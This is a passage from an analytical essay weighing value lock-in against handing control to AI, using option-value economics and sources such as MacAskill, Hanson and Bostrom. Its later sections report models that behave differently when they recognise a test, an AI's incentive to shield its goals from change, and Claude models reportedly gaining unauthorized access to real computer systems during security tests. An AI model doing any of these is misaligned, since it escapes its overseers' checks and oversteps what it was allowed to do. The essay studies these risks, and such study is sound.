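That threshold seems alarmingly low for a system with a billion users, but the weights would probably shrink as the number of users grew. Qiu and colleagues point out that a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends. An adviser that averaged its users would give each a weight of 1/(N − 1). The product would then be λ₂, and the group would go wrong only if people trusted the adviser more than they trusted themselves.

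Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model. Each copy held an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an authority that read all the opinions and broadcast a summary. On all four questions tested, the group converged near one end of the scale. On the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the group went from two opposing camps to near unanimity after 200 rounds. This is weak evidence about people, since the researchers told the copies how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence from outside the loop.

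For data on real users, Qiu and colleagues used about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. They arranged the concepts in users' messages in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. If the feedback loop exists, diversity should start to fall faster when a version of ChatGPT trained on newer human data replaces an older one. Other influences usually change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend on those dates would suggest that the new version caused it.

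On Qiu and colleagues' main measure, the trend in diversity bent downward at all three version changes. Over the whole year, however, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, new versions appeared to reduce diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not. They call the evidence early-stage.

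The study also measured what people write to a chatbot about, which may differ from what they believe. People who start using the chatbot mainly for one kind of task will mention fewer concepts even if none of their values have changed. Developers can also still retrain the models, and users can check facts or stop listening to them. For now, the loop looks more like a reason why people who are free to revise their values might fail to do so than like an absorbing state.

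### The lock-in paradox

The technology that makes lock-in possible won't disappear after a few dangerous decades, so the yearly probability of lock-in will fall toward zero only if people reduce it, probably through rules that are themselves hard to remove. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. His suggestions include protecting free speech and, by analogy with antitrust law, stopping any single country from becoming too populous. He rejects leaving everything to competition, because the ideologies that produced the most military power would then suppress the rest.

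The economist Robin Hanson thinks that trying to prevent value lock-in may cause it. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022) distinguishes lock-in by an immortal power that takes over the world from lock-in through competition that gradually selects the fittest values. A central power strong enough to secure a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could itself take over. Hanson expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under free competition, and he complains that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk.

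Hanson also argues that irreversible change usually comes from many small choices that add up over a few decades, and rarely from one big decision that an authority could forbid. Stopping all such change for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. People who grew up in such a static world might come to think it ideal. If ending it required a broad consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, adds that restrictions on physical progress could damage people's rationality and their ability to make moral progress, which would defeat the purpose of the reflection.

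An authority helps only if it prevents more risk of lock-in than it adds. Suppose the yearly probability of lock-in without it is 1 percent, and the authority would prevent four fifths of that. If it also has a 0.5 percent chance each year of entrenching itself, the total yearly risk falls to 0.7 percent, and the chance of staying open for a century rises from 37 to about 50 percent. If that chance is 1 percent instead, the total rises to 1.2 percent, and the chance of staying open for a century falls to 30 percent. Hanson in effect thinks the authority would add more risk than it prevents.

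Defenders of the long reflection mostly reply that they want less authority than he supposes. Ord guesses that humanity could become safe from catastrophe with the bare minimum of binding international rules. MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which a strong world government would be a mistake. It would cut the risk of extinction from terrorist bioweapons this century from 1 percent to zero, but also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5 percent less valuable at all later times. If the future is otherwise worth 100, refusing the government gives 99 on average and accepting it gives 95. MacAskill and Assadi prefer measures that only postpone lock-in, such as a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, or treaties that lapse unless governments reauthorize them.

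In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) uses the idea of escape velocity to describe how a civilization could stay open through a series of short extensions. As AI begins to improve very quickly, the leading country could pause development for a month, probably without losing its lead. Its leaders might then see that they needed another month, and then several more. Similarly, a global convention could spend a month writing a constitution that lasted only a year, and then renegotiate it. Nobody would have to create a world authority meant to last 10,000 years at the outset, and each extension would draw on better information and AI advice than people have now.

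In a comment on the proposal, Jacob Watts objects that a series of ever longer-lasting constitutions is itself a gradual slide into lock-in. He also sees less reason to expect this process to speed up than a dictator's rise, because a dictator wants power throughout and uses it to get more, while people who are deliberating may change their motives as they go. Another commenter fears that opponents of a short pause will fight it harder once they hear that it may lead to a long one.

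The one advantage of renewable rules over permanent ones is that they end if people can't agree to keep them. That protects against an authority that nobody wants any longer, but much less against one whose officials control the renewal vote. Also, if a pause ends because of a disagreement, the world goes back to the competition that made the pause seem necessary.

Competition can take the choice away from everyone. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes an "evolutionary future", in which rivalry pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the rise of agriculture as an example of a momentous change that happened this way. He thinks a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent such a future in principle, and he finds it hard to see what else could. But these conditions, which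 can let people choose their direction, are close to the ones that MacAskill says could make values permanent. Without them, values can keep changing, but later decision-makers may have little power to act on what they learn.

Coordination between states and an advantage for defenders are safer than a world government in one respect, because they leave several independent powers in place. If each of ten powers has a 1 percent chance a year of locking in its own values, and none can conquer the others, the chance that all ten have done so within a century is only about 1 percent, but within a thousand years it is almost certain. Having several powers therefore delays complete lock-in but does not prevent it, and the delay is shorter if they all run on similar AI systems or copy each other's constitutions.

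### Doubts that anything can last forever

Hanson also doubts that permanent lock-in is likely. AI systems may be immortal, but immortality doesn't guarantee stable values. Cities, clubs and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but people keep changing it and it decays. Immortal beings could also keep competing with each other. He thinks MacAskill's argument requires a single AI system to outgrow all of humanity very quickly, which he considers unlikely. He estimates that even a power that ruled Earth's civilization for ages would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

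In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik agrees that agents have strong reasons to keep their goals from drifting, but thinks this would be very difficult in complicated and chaotic systems. He isn't sure that even a superintelligent civilization would manage it. If it did, its values might by then have drifted far from those of anyone alive today.

MacAskill can accept part of this, because he says an effect only has to last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime to count. Hanson's billion years is 100,000 times as long as the long reflection, so a power that lasted until the aliens arrived would be permanent for most human purposes. The objection about decaying values is stronger. Checking AI systems against a stored original guards against accidental changes to their goals, but it helps less if the original misreads the constitution because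 of a flaw in its own reasoning.

If lock-in can end, a civilization has some chance each year of leaving it, as well as some chance of entering it. If the chance is 1 percent for entering and 0.1 percent for leaving, open periods last 100 years on average and locked ones last 1,000, so the civilization is open about one year in eleven. The balance between the two probabilities then matters more than whether either state is permanent, and making lock-in easier to escape can help as much as making it less likely.

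This weakens the case for keeping values open, because later people could eventually undo a mistake made now. Like the government that could cheaply restore its valley, present evaluators would have less reason to give up near-term gains to avoid the mistake. The case for commitment is also weaker, because if no set of values can last, evaluators who fix good ones give up moral learning for protection that will wear off. And if Tomasik is right that values may drift a long way before anyone can fix them, a commitment made today may not last long enough to matter, while people who leave values open today may have no say in the ones that eventually last.

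## What the option is worth when human value change is compared with a single replacement by AI

Present evaluators who could hand the world to an AI system with fixed values have to weigh that offer against a future in which people keep control but may lose it or use it badly. Suppose they score each future from 0, for one no better than an empty universe, to 100, for the best they can conceive, with negative scores for anything worse than emptiness. The comparison then needs seven numbers:

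- m is what the future is worth if they commit to the AI's values now.
- c is the cost of keeping human values open instead.
- s is the chance that the option to revise survives until people can use it, which depends on the yearly risk of lock-in.
- q is the chance that later revision, if it happens, is moral learning and not drift.
- H is what the future is worth after learning.
- D is what it is worth after drift.
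- L is what it is worth if the option is lost and some other set of values becomes permanent.

Keeping values open is worth

V(open) = s[qH + (1 − q)D] + (1 − s)L − c

and the evaluators should commit if m is larger. Take m = 40, H = 90, D = 30, L = 10 and c = 2. These numbers show how the quantities interact and don't estimate any of them. With s = 0.8, V(open) comes to 24 + 48q, which exceeds 40 if q is above one third. In general, the chance of learning has to be above

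q* = [m + c − sD − (1 − s)L] / [s(H − D)]

| Chance that the option survives (s) | Chance of learning needed (q*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 1 |

If s is below 0.4, even people certain to learn would lose the option too often for the learning to be worthwhile.

Now suppose q is 0.5. Keeping values open is worth 48 at s = 0.8, which is 8 more than committing. Any one of these changes would wipe out the difference:

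| Quantity | Value used | Value at which committing is just as good |
|---|---|---|
| m | 40 | 48 |
| H | 90 | 70 |
| D | 30 | 10 |
| L | 10 | −30 |
| c | 2 | 10 |
| s | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| q | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The cost of waiting is one of the least important numbers in the argument, although the usual objection is that people would have to accept a worse result now. The cost would have to be five times as large to matter, and for a long future even the estimate of 2 is probably too high. The survival chance, s, leaves much less room for error. With a lock-in risk of 0.1 percent a year, s stays above 0.64 for about 446 years, but with a risk of 1 percent, it does so for only about 44.

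D is lower than m here because people whose values have drifted may no longer want the AI's values. They could still adopt those values and get 40, just as the government in the valley example could always fall back on development, but if they don't want to, they end up with 30. If they would still accept the AI's values, drift would be worth 40 and the break-even q at s = 0.8 would fall from one third to one fifth. The formula also uses a single average for the value of learning. If people in bad futures are the least likely to learn, H should be lower, because learning will then happen mostly where there is less to correct.

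### An AI whose values look better than human drift

In the example so far, the AI would do better than people whose values drift, 40 against 30, but worse than people who learn. If q were zero, the evaluators should hand over control, because keeping it would be worth only 24. They refuse at q = 0.5 because the handover would stop them from ever using what they might learn.

A handover that people could undo shows what irreversibility contributes. The world runs on the AI's values while people go on thinking. If they learn something better, they take control back and get 90. If they merely drift, we assume they leave the AI in place and get 40. With the same s, L and c, the reversible handover is worth 52, compared with 48 for never handing over. The objection to the AI therefore depends entirely on the handover being irreversible.

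If the AI's values are simply bad, the case against handing over control doesn't depend on option value. Suppose m is 20. Keeping control is then better even if nobody ever learns anything, and people should refuse even a handover they could undo, which would be worth 44 to them against 48 for keeping control. Many objections to rule by AI are of this kind. Someone who thinks the system would care about the wrong things has a good reason to reject it, but that reason comes from comparing two sets of values.

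A handover to AI may be impossible to reverse. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect any AI takeover of the main decisions to be irreversible, because AI capabilities grow so much faster than human ones. They infer that people can't solve alignment (giving AI goals compatible with long-run human flourishing) by trial and error, since the first attempt that matters has to succeed. A small trial might not help, because a system's good behaviour while running one city under supervision doesn't show that it would give up control when it was able to refuse.

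### An AI whose values are uncertain

In practice, m is an average over very different possibilities. Suppose the AI on offer is equally likely to have good values, worth 80, or bad ones, worth 0, so that the average is still 40. If nobody can find out which it has before handing over control, the uncertainty makes no difference to people who care only about expected value.

It does matter to people who dislike risk. Suppose they value each future by the square root of its score. The gamble on the AI is then as good to them as a guaranteed score of 20. Keeping control, even with no chance of learning, is as good as a guaranteed 23, so they refuse the AI although its average score is far higher. Growiec and Prettner reach a similar result for economic growth and human extinction. At what they consider a realistic level of risk aversion, the planner in their model may prefer to do without transformative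 AI if the risk of extinction can't be brought to zero. The result reverses only if people's satisfaction can keep rising without limit as they consume more. Like Weisbrod's option value, this reason for keeping control depends on attitudes to risk.

Quasi-option value comes in if people can test the AI before they decide. Suppose a good system always passes the test and a bad one passes with probability f. People can hand over control after a pass and keep it after a fail, or ignore the result if that is better. With s = 0.8, the best plan is worth:

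| Chance that a bad system passes (f) | If human learning has an even chance (q = 0.5) | If humans never learn (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No test available | 48 | 40 |
| 0 | 64 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 46 |
| 0.9 | 48 | 41.2 |

Surprisingly, someone who expects no moral progress from humanity, and would hand over control today if no test existed, should still accept a loss of up to 12 from delay in exchange for a perfect test (right-hand column). The test gives information about the AI, not about morality. This argument for delay is therefore much easier to defend than the one from moral learning, since even a person who is certain about values can be unsure what a particular machine has learned. It also supports a shorter delay, which ends once the test is good enough.

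However, a weak test can be worthless. At q = 0.5, if bad systems pass more than two thirds of the time, people should keep control whatever the result.

The need for a test also depends on irreversibility. If people could take control back at any time, they could hand it over and see what happened. But a bad system with full control would not let them act on what they saw, so they need the test beforehand.

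### An AI that goes on revising its values

Handing control to an AI need not fix any values. People could choose a system that keeps questioning its aims and revises them in response to arguments. The transfer of control would be permanent, but the values would stay open to change, so this would not strictly be a one-time replacement, and an objection to value lock-in would not apply to it.

The same formula can describe such a system, with its own chances. Suppose an AI in sole control has a 95 percent chance of staying open to revision, because it faces fewer rivals than people do, and suppose that waiting has no cost. If its learning is worth 90, like human learning, the handover is worth:

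| Chance that the AI's revisions are learning | If its drift is worth 30, like human drift | If its drift is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.33 | 48 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 57.5 | 43.3 |
| 0.6 | 63.2 | 51.8 |

Keeping control, with an even chance that humans learn, was worth 48. To match that value, an AI whose drift is no worse than ours needs only a one in three chance of learning. If its drift leads somewhere worthless, it needs a chance above 56 percent. There is some reason to expect AI drift to be worse. Human values vary a great deal, but nearly all people feel pain and love somebody, which limits how far their values change, and nothing guarantees a similar limit for an AI.

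If the AI can also revise its values, deciding whether to trust it with revision mainly means comparing how it would change values with how people would. The objection to the AI is then that its way is worse. Irreversibility still raises the stakes, because people couldn't withdraw if the AI's revisions went wrong. But since both options keep values open to change, a defender of human control has to explain why human revisions are more likely than the AI's to reflect learning.

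In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), considers a closely related choice between the "coherent extrapolated volition" of the AI model Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human, meaning roughly the values each would reach after ideal reflection. He calls the choice close and would probably pick Claude, though he remains very worried about the alignment of future systems. This is one researcher's judgment about one model, and the comparison favors the AI by setting it against a single median human. Without a handover, control would stay with billions of people who disagree and can correct each other.

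The AI's 95 percent chance of staying open to change may also be too high. Growiec and Prettner repeat a common argument that an AI with almost any open-ended goal will try to protect that goal from change, since it can't pursue a goal it no longer has. A system that says it will go on revising its values might stop once nobody can make it continue. If the chance of staying open is 50 percent, then with q = 0.5 and drift worth 30, the handover is worth 35, which is less than either keeping control or the fixed values at the start.

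### How well anyone can know m

The evaluators can't observe m, so they have to use a system's behavior in tests and in ordinary use to infer what its values would produce if it had power over everything for a very long time. Errors in the tests matter even to someone who cares only about averages, because people will offer control to whichever system looks best, and it will look best partly because it was lucky in the tests.

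Suppose systems of some type are worth 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and one of them scores 60 on the best available tests. If both the true values and the test errors follow bell curves, the estimate of m should move from the score toward the average, and further if the tests are noisier:

| Standard deviation of test errors | Best estimate of m | Chance of human learning needed at s = 0.8 |
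|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 28 | 0.08 |

So the same score can justify a handover or come nowhere near it, depending on how good the tests are.

Developers' evidence in 2026 suggests that the tests are far from good enough for this purpose. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three methods: fixed sets of test cases, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that each has limitations. For example, a model may recognize a test and behave differently in it. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for the model Claude Opus 4.6, its main disagreement was that this awareness might have weakened the company's alignment assessment. In the example of the equally likely good and bad AI, test awareness raises f, especially for systems that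 have bad behavior to conceal.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) considers it "very unlikely" that severe misalignment pervades a model's behavior without anyone knowing. Some of the evidence is weaker, however. For example, Anthropic's experience with training processes designed to produce misaligned models suggests only that this is "somewhat unlikely". The company also lists ways it might be wrong, including that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes and that dangerous traits may appear suddenly as models grow. It raised its rating of the risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes to recent cybersecurity incidents.

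In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because training had given them good values or the safeguards were strong. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions.

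This matters a great deal for m. If a model is safe because it is weak, its safety is almost no evidence of how it would behave in charge of the world, since a handover removes the limit that made it safe. Even a well-supported finding of low risk would cover only current uses, and being unlikely to cause a catastrophe in those uses is a much lower standard than being fit to govern permanently.

Shaping values is difficult too. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads work at Anthropic on understanding what happens inside models, and so has good access to them. Poor generalization matters for a permanent handover because almost all the situations the AI would face would be unlike its training. In three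 of the incidents behind the changed risk rating, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents partly to poor security and partly to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in earlier models, so recognizing them was not enough to remove them. Motivated reasoning is especially bad in an AI meant to revise its own values, because the AI would tend to find reasons for whatever it already wanted.

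Faults that people can define and measure may be easier to correct. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the failures significantly, kept working on a test the agents hadn't trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. If this continues, developers may soon be able to remove most faults they can write a good test for. But nobody can write a test for a moral error that nobody has noticed, and such errors are the main reason to keep values open to change.

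Waiting won't necessarily make m easier to know. Researchers are working on the problem, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), for example, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, a subject still dominated by qualitative arguments. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models become harder to read faster than the tools for reading them improve, people could wait ten years and know less about the systems available then than they know about today's. Delay has quasi-option value only if people use it to develop better tests, and it would be more useful if the systems changed less in the meantime.

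### Whether human values have stayed open

The formula treats the human side as open until some lock-in ends it, but real changes of value also close options one at a time. In 1562 the friar Diego de Landa burned the Maya books he could find in Yucatán, and only four Maya books are known to survive. If someone now suspected that Maya scribes understood something important about how to live, they could recover very little of it. Farming closed off foraging more gradually, by letting populations grow far beyond what wild food could support. After that, most people couldn't have gone back to foraging even if they had wanted to.

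Some closed options do reopen. Lucretius's poem *On the Nature of Things*, which sets out Epicurean philosophy, had hardly any readers in medieval Europe until Poggio Bracciolini found a manuscript in 1417. Epicurean ideas then became influential again, but only because somebody had kept a copy. People also invent new outlooks, and Europeans probably have at least as many moral ideas to choose from today as they did in 1400. But option value depends on whether people who learn which outlook is better can still adopt it, not on how many outlooks there are.

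Suppose that in a share x of the cases where people learn, the best course has already become impossible and they have to settle for a future worth 50 instead of 90. With s = 0.8 and q = 0.5, keeping values open is then worth 48 − 16x. If x reaches one half, keeping values open no longer has an advantage over replacement by the AI, even though there has been no lock-in and people have learned just as much.

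This weakens the contrast between human change and a replacement by AI without removing it. A replacement with fixed values closes every option at once, including the chance to regret it. Human change usually closes only some options in some places, and outsiders or a forgotten manuscript can preserve the rest. But if irreversibility is a reason to delay handing over control, it is also a reason to delay other large changes that people can't undo. Someone who had applied this reasoning strictly in 1750 might have tried to hold back the Industrial Revolution. A defender can answer that few people in 1750 could have learned anything useful from a delay. That answer is sensible, but it requires anyone who wants a delay now to say what people would learn from it.

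People may also give up control to AI without deciding to. Growiec and Prettner point out that firms and individuals have an incentive to let AI make more of their decisions because it is cheaper and faster, and that those who hold back may lose to competitors who don't. Each step can look reversible, but all of them together may not be. If this has a 20 percent chance of ending human control in a world that would otherwise have kept its options open, s falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If losing control this way is also no better than other kinds of lock-in, and q = 0.5, keeping values open is worth 40, the same as deliberately handing over control.

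## Where the economic model stops applying to a whole civilization

Economists built the model of quasi-option value for choices like whether to dam a river and flood a valley. In such a choice, only one alternative is permanent, information arrives whether or not anyone builds the dam, and the planner can put a probability on each outcome. A civilization deciding whether to settle its values may meet none of these conditions.

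### When waiting also loses something for good

In the valley example, the government could wait and still build the same dam later. Suppose instead that farms downstream will turn to desert without water, so that a later dam is worth less than 5. Waiting was worth 7.8 and building at once was worth 7.0, but waiting becomes the worse choice if the later dam is worth less than about 3.7. If the farms are gone and the later dam is worth nothing, waiting is worth only 4.8, and learning what the valley is worth is useless because no decision depends on it.

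*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility that work in opposite directions. Pollution can do permanent damage, which is a reason to control it before its effects are fully known. But controls such as scrubbers for coal plants require spending that can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait.

In Pindyck's basic model, option value is a reason to delay protecting the environment. The harm from each unit of pollution varies unpredictably, and society can pay once to end emissions. It should pay only when the harm reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the level at which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favor paying, where γ depends on the discount rate and on the harm's trend and volatility. With a discount rate of 4 percent, a volatility of 20 percent and no trend, γ is 2, so society should wait until the harm is twice that level.

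In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) studied the tension between two kinds of irreversibility, sunk investment in emission controls and the permanence of emissions. According to Pindyck, Kolstad had earlier found that faster learning favors lower emissions now if controls involve no sunk cost, but has an ambiguous effect if they do. In a two-period numerical model of greenhouse gases, sunk capital had a much stronger effect than the permanence of the gases. Saphores and Carr found no simple rule for when uncertainty is small, but concluded that society should curb emissions immediately when uncertainty is large enough.

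Measures that keep values open can also cause irreversible losses. A long pause in AI development, for example, would use up political goodwill and delay benefits, and nobody could recover these losses if the danger proved imaginary. Someone can therefore accept the theory of option value and still want to wait before committing to such a pause.

Doing nothing can also be the irreversible choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, give the example of a lake polluted by nutrients. Even after the pollution stops, the trout may never return, because another fish has taken their place. If people don't control the pollution in time, they lose the option of having a healthy lake. Similarly, a society that neglects its habits of open argument for long enough may lose the ability to revise its values, even if nobody decided to make those values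 permanent.

Fisher and Hanemann's model corrects the usual estimate by the difference between what later knowledge would be worth after acting and what it would be worth after not acting. In the original valley example, knowledge was worth nothing after building, so the correction always favored waiting. It also favors waiting over a complete value lock-in, after which nobody can act on anything they learn. Two-sided irreversibility weakens the case for keeping values open because waiting then causes permanent losses too. It reverses the case only if waiting loses more than the knowledge is worth, or leaves people less able to use the knowledge than committing would.

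### When better information favors less flexibility

Arrow and Fisher's result applies when the choice is all-or-nothing or when benefits rise in proportion to the amount preserved. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein found that when people can choose any amount and benefits are not proportional, the prospect of learning doesn't always favor the more flexible choice.

Let x be the first choice, and let J(x, π) be the best expected value attainable later, where π stands for the probabilities people will hold by then. The slope of J with respect to x is what a little more x now adds to later value. Under Epstein's theorem, better information favors a lower x if that slope is a concave function of π (bending downward) and a higher x if it is convex (bending upward). If the slope is neither concave nor convex in π, the theorem does not determine whether better information favors a lower or higher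 x.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, discuss his example of a person who spreads her spending over three periods. Saving is the flexible choice, because money she spends now is gone. Suppose she has 100, and whatever she saves in the first period keeps its value. Whatever she saves in the second will either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal chances. She may or may not learn which before she makes the second choice. The best amount to save in the first period depends on how much satisfaction she gets from spending an amount c:

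| Satisfaction from spending c | Saved if she won't learn | Saved if she will learn |
|---|---|---|
| 2√c | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| −1/c | 71.1 | 70.3 |

Someone with the first kind of satisfaction doesn't much mind uneven spending, so she saves more to take advantage of what she learns. Someone with the second kind strongly dislikes uneven spending. Learning lets her divide her money better between the last two periods, so she needs less for them and spends more now.

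Environmental economics has similar results. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) study a good whose consumption may cause damage later. With preferences like those in the table, the prospect of scientific progress gives the first kind of person reason to do more prevention now, and the second kind reason to do less. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. In an empirical version of the model, they found that the prospect of learning favored cutting emissions less now for most parameter values.

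A generation that expects wiser successors could reason like the second saver. If later people will make better use of what they inherit, present people may not need to sacrifice as much for them.

Narain and colleagues think such exceptions are rare. The saver's case depends on her strong dislike of uneven spending, and they argue it doesn't arise when benefits simply add up over time. They also point out that people can misidentify the flexible choice. Suppose a firm must decide now how many machines to have but can hire workers later. Having few machines leaves it the widest range of possible output if workers can easily replace machines, but otherwise it needs many. Similarly, a society with few settled institutions may look open but be unable to carry out most of what it might later want to do.

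Epstein's result weakens arguments about matters of degree, such as how many laws to entrench or how much wealth to save for later generations. It doesn't affect the argument against complete lock-in, because that choice is all or nothing, and better information can only raise the value of the option that lets people act on it.

### What delay means for people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. The operation might kill the patient, but the disease will if left untreated. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligent AI might find ways to prevent most of those deaths.

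He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that successful AI would keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

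These figures compare launching now with never launching. People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose 2.5 percent of people die each year and the risk from launching falls by a tenth each year. In a simple version of Bostrom's model, the best delay is about nine years if that risk starts at 50 percent, and less than a year if it starts at 20 percent. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually under ten years, unless the risk starts very high and safety improves slowly. He suggests moving quickly to advanced AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

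He counts only the interests of people who already exist, and notes his earlier result that very long delays can be best if future generations count too. The difference matters for an argument made in an online debate about pausing AI, that a 2 percent better chance of utopia matters far more than getting there ten years sooner. If the good future lasts more than 500 years, ten years are less than 2 percent of it, so the delay is worthwhile. But at the same death rate, 22 percent of the people alive today would die during those ten years. If only people alive today count, a gain of two percentage points is far too small to justify the delay.

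Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, supports faster AI development largely because he expects it to bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, partly because he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

The online debate also returned to whether people should have delayed the Industrial Revolution to preserve option value. A defender of caution replied, correctly, that its good results don't prove that caution would have been wrong beforehand. A better answer is that the Industrial Revolution changed people's values enormously but left them free to change again, so a rule against fixing values in place would have allowed it, even if a general rule against large changes might not have.

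The same distinction limits what Bostrom's figures imply for value lock-in. The people who die during a delay need medical technology, and curing cancer doesn't require anyone to settle civilization's values permanently. His figures favor lock-in over openness only if people can't get the cure without the permanent values, and only for those who give future generations little or no weight. A long reflection that withheld the cure for 10,000 years would be terrible for everyone now alive.

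### Learning by taking a small irreversible step

The government in the original valley example learned by waiting, whereas oil companies have to drill to learn. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) assumes that people may learn either way and are more likely to learn if they develop more. It defines testing value as the gain from being able to learn by developing as well as by waiting.

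Suppose the government will learn nothing by waiting but can flood part of the valley as a test, and that all benefits are proportional to area. If the test shows that nature is worth 12, the government keeps the rest wild. Otherwise it develops the rest later. With some invented chances of success, the plans are worth:

| Share flooded as a test | Chance of learning the valley's worth | Expected total |
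|---|---|---|
| All of it, without a test | – | 7.0 |
| 1 percent | 50% | 6.4 |
| 5 percent | 80% | 7.2 |
| 20 percent | 95% | 7.5 |
| 50 percent | 100% | 7.4 |

The best of these plans is to flood a fifth of the valley. Without the test, the government would have flooded all of it, so a small irreversible step can preserve more than an all-or-nothing choice. Attanasi and Montesano also find that testing value can lead a decision-maker to preserve more.

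They also found, to their surprise, that testing becomes more valuable when people are more likely to learn by waiting. In the example, flooding 1 percent as a test is a poor plan on its own. With an even chance of also learning without a test, it is worth 7.1, which is slightly more than developing everything now and more than the 6.4 from waiting alone. Together, the two ways of learning justify holding back the other 99 percent.

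A community that lives by new values while everyone else watches may be the nearest thing to a small trial of them. Most of Israel's kibbutzim, collective settlements with a small share of the country's population, raised children in communal houses, where they slept apart from their parents. The founders hoped this would free women and make people more equal. Many parents came to dislike the arrangement, including some who had grown up with it, and the kibbutzim had abandoned it by the end of the 1990s. Outsiders learned something about family life and equality without adopting the practice themselves.

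Such a trial is reversible only for the society around it, since the children raised in it can't have their childhoods again. Members also have to be free to leave. Outsiders have to judge the results by more than whether members are glad they joined, because people grow attached to lives they would not have chosen. Even a good trial can't test everything. A pacifist village inside a country with an army shows what pacifists are like as neighbors, but not what happens when nobody has an army.

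If people learn about values mainly by living with them, postponing every irreversible step is a mistake. A long reflection in which ten billion people debated but nobody tried anything might produce very little knowledge. This weakens the case for waiting and supports open-ended change, which allows many trials to run at once. The same argument does not support a one-time replacement, because nobody would be left outside the trial to learn from it.

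### One choice without agreed probabilities

A large company that loses money on one factory can make it back on others, and market prices help it estimate what the option to build is worth. A civilization chooses only once whether to fix its values for good, and there is no market price for the result. Some people conclude that expected value is irrelevant to this choice because gains and losses can't average out over a single decision.

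Expected utility theory can apply to a choice made only once. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved, without assuming that choices are repeated, that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. But as Heal and Millner (2017) explain in *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics*, such a person must act as if she had a precise probability for every event, however little she knows. Critics think it can be more rational to admit to having no such probability.

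Heal and Millner show that the problem is serious even in climate science. They plot twenty published probability distributions for how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Simply averaging the distributions is a bad idea because many of the models behind them share data and assumptions. We have even less evidence for estimating the chance that the next thousand years of moral change will be learning rather than drift.

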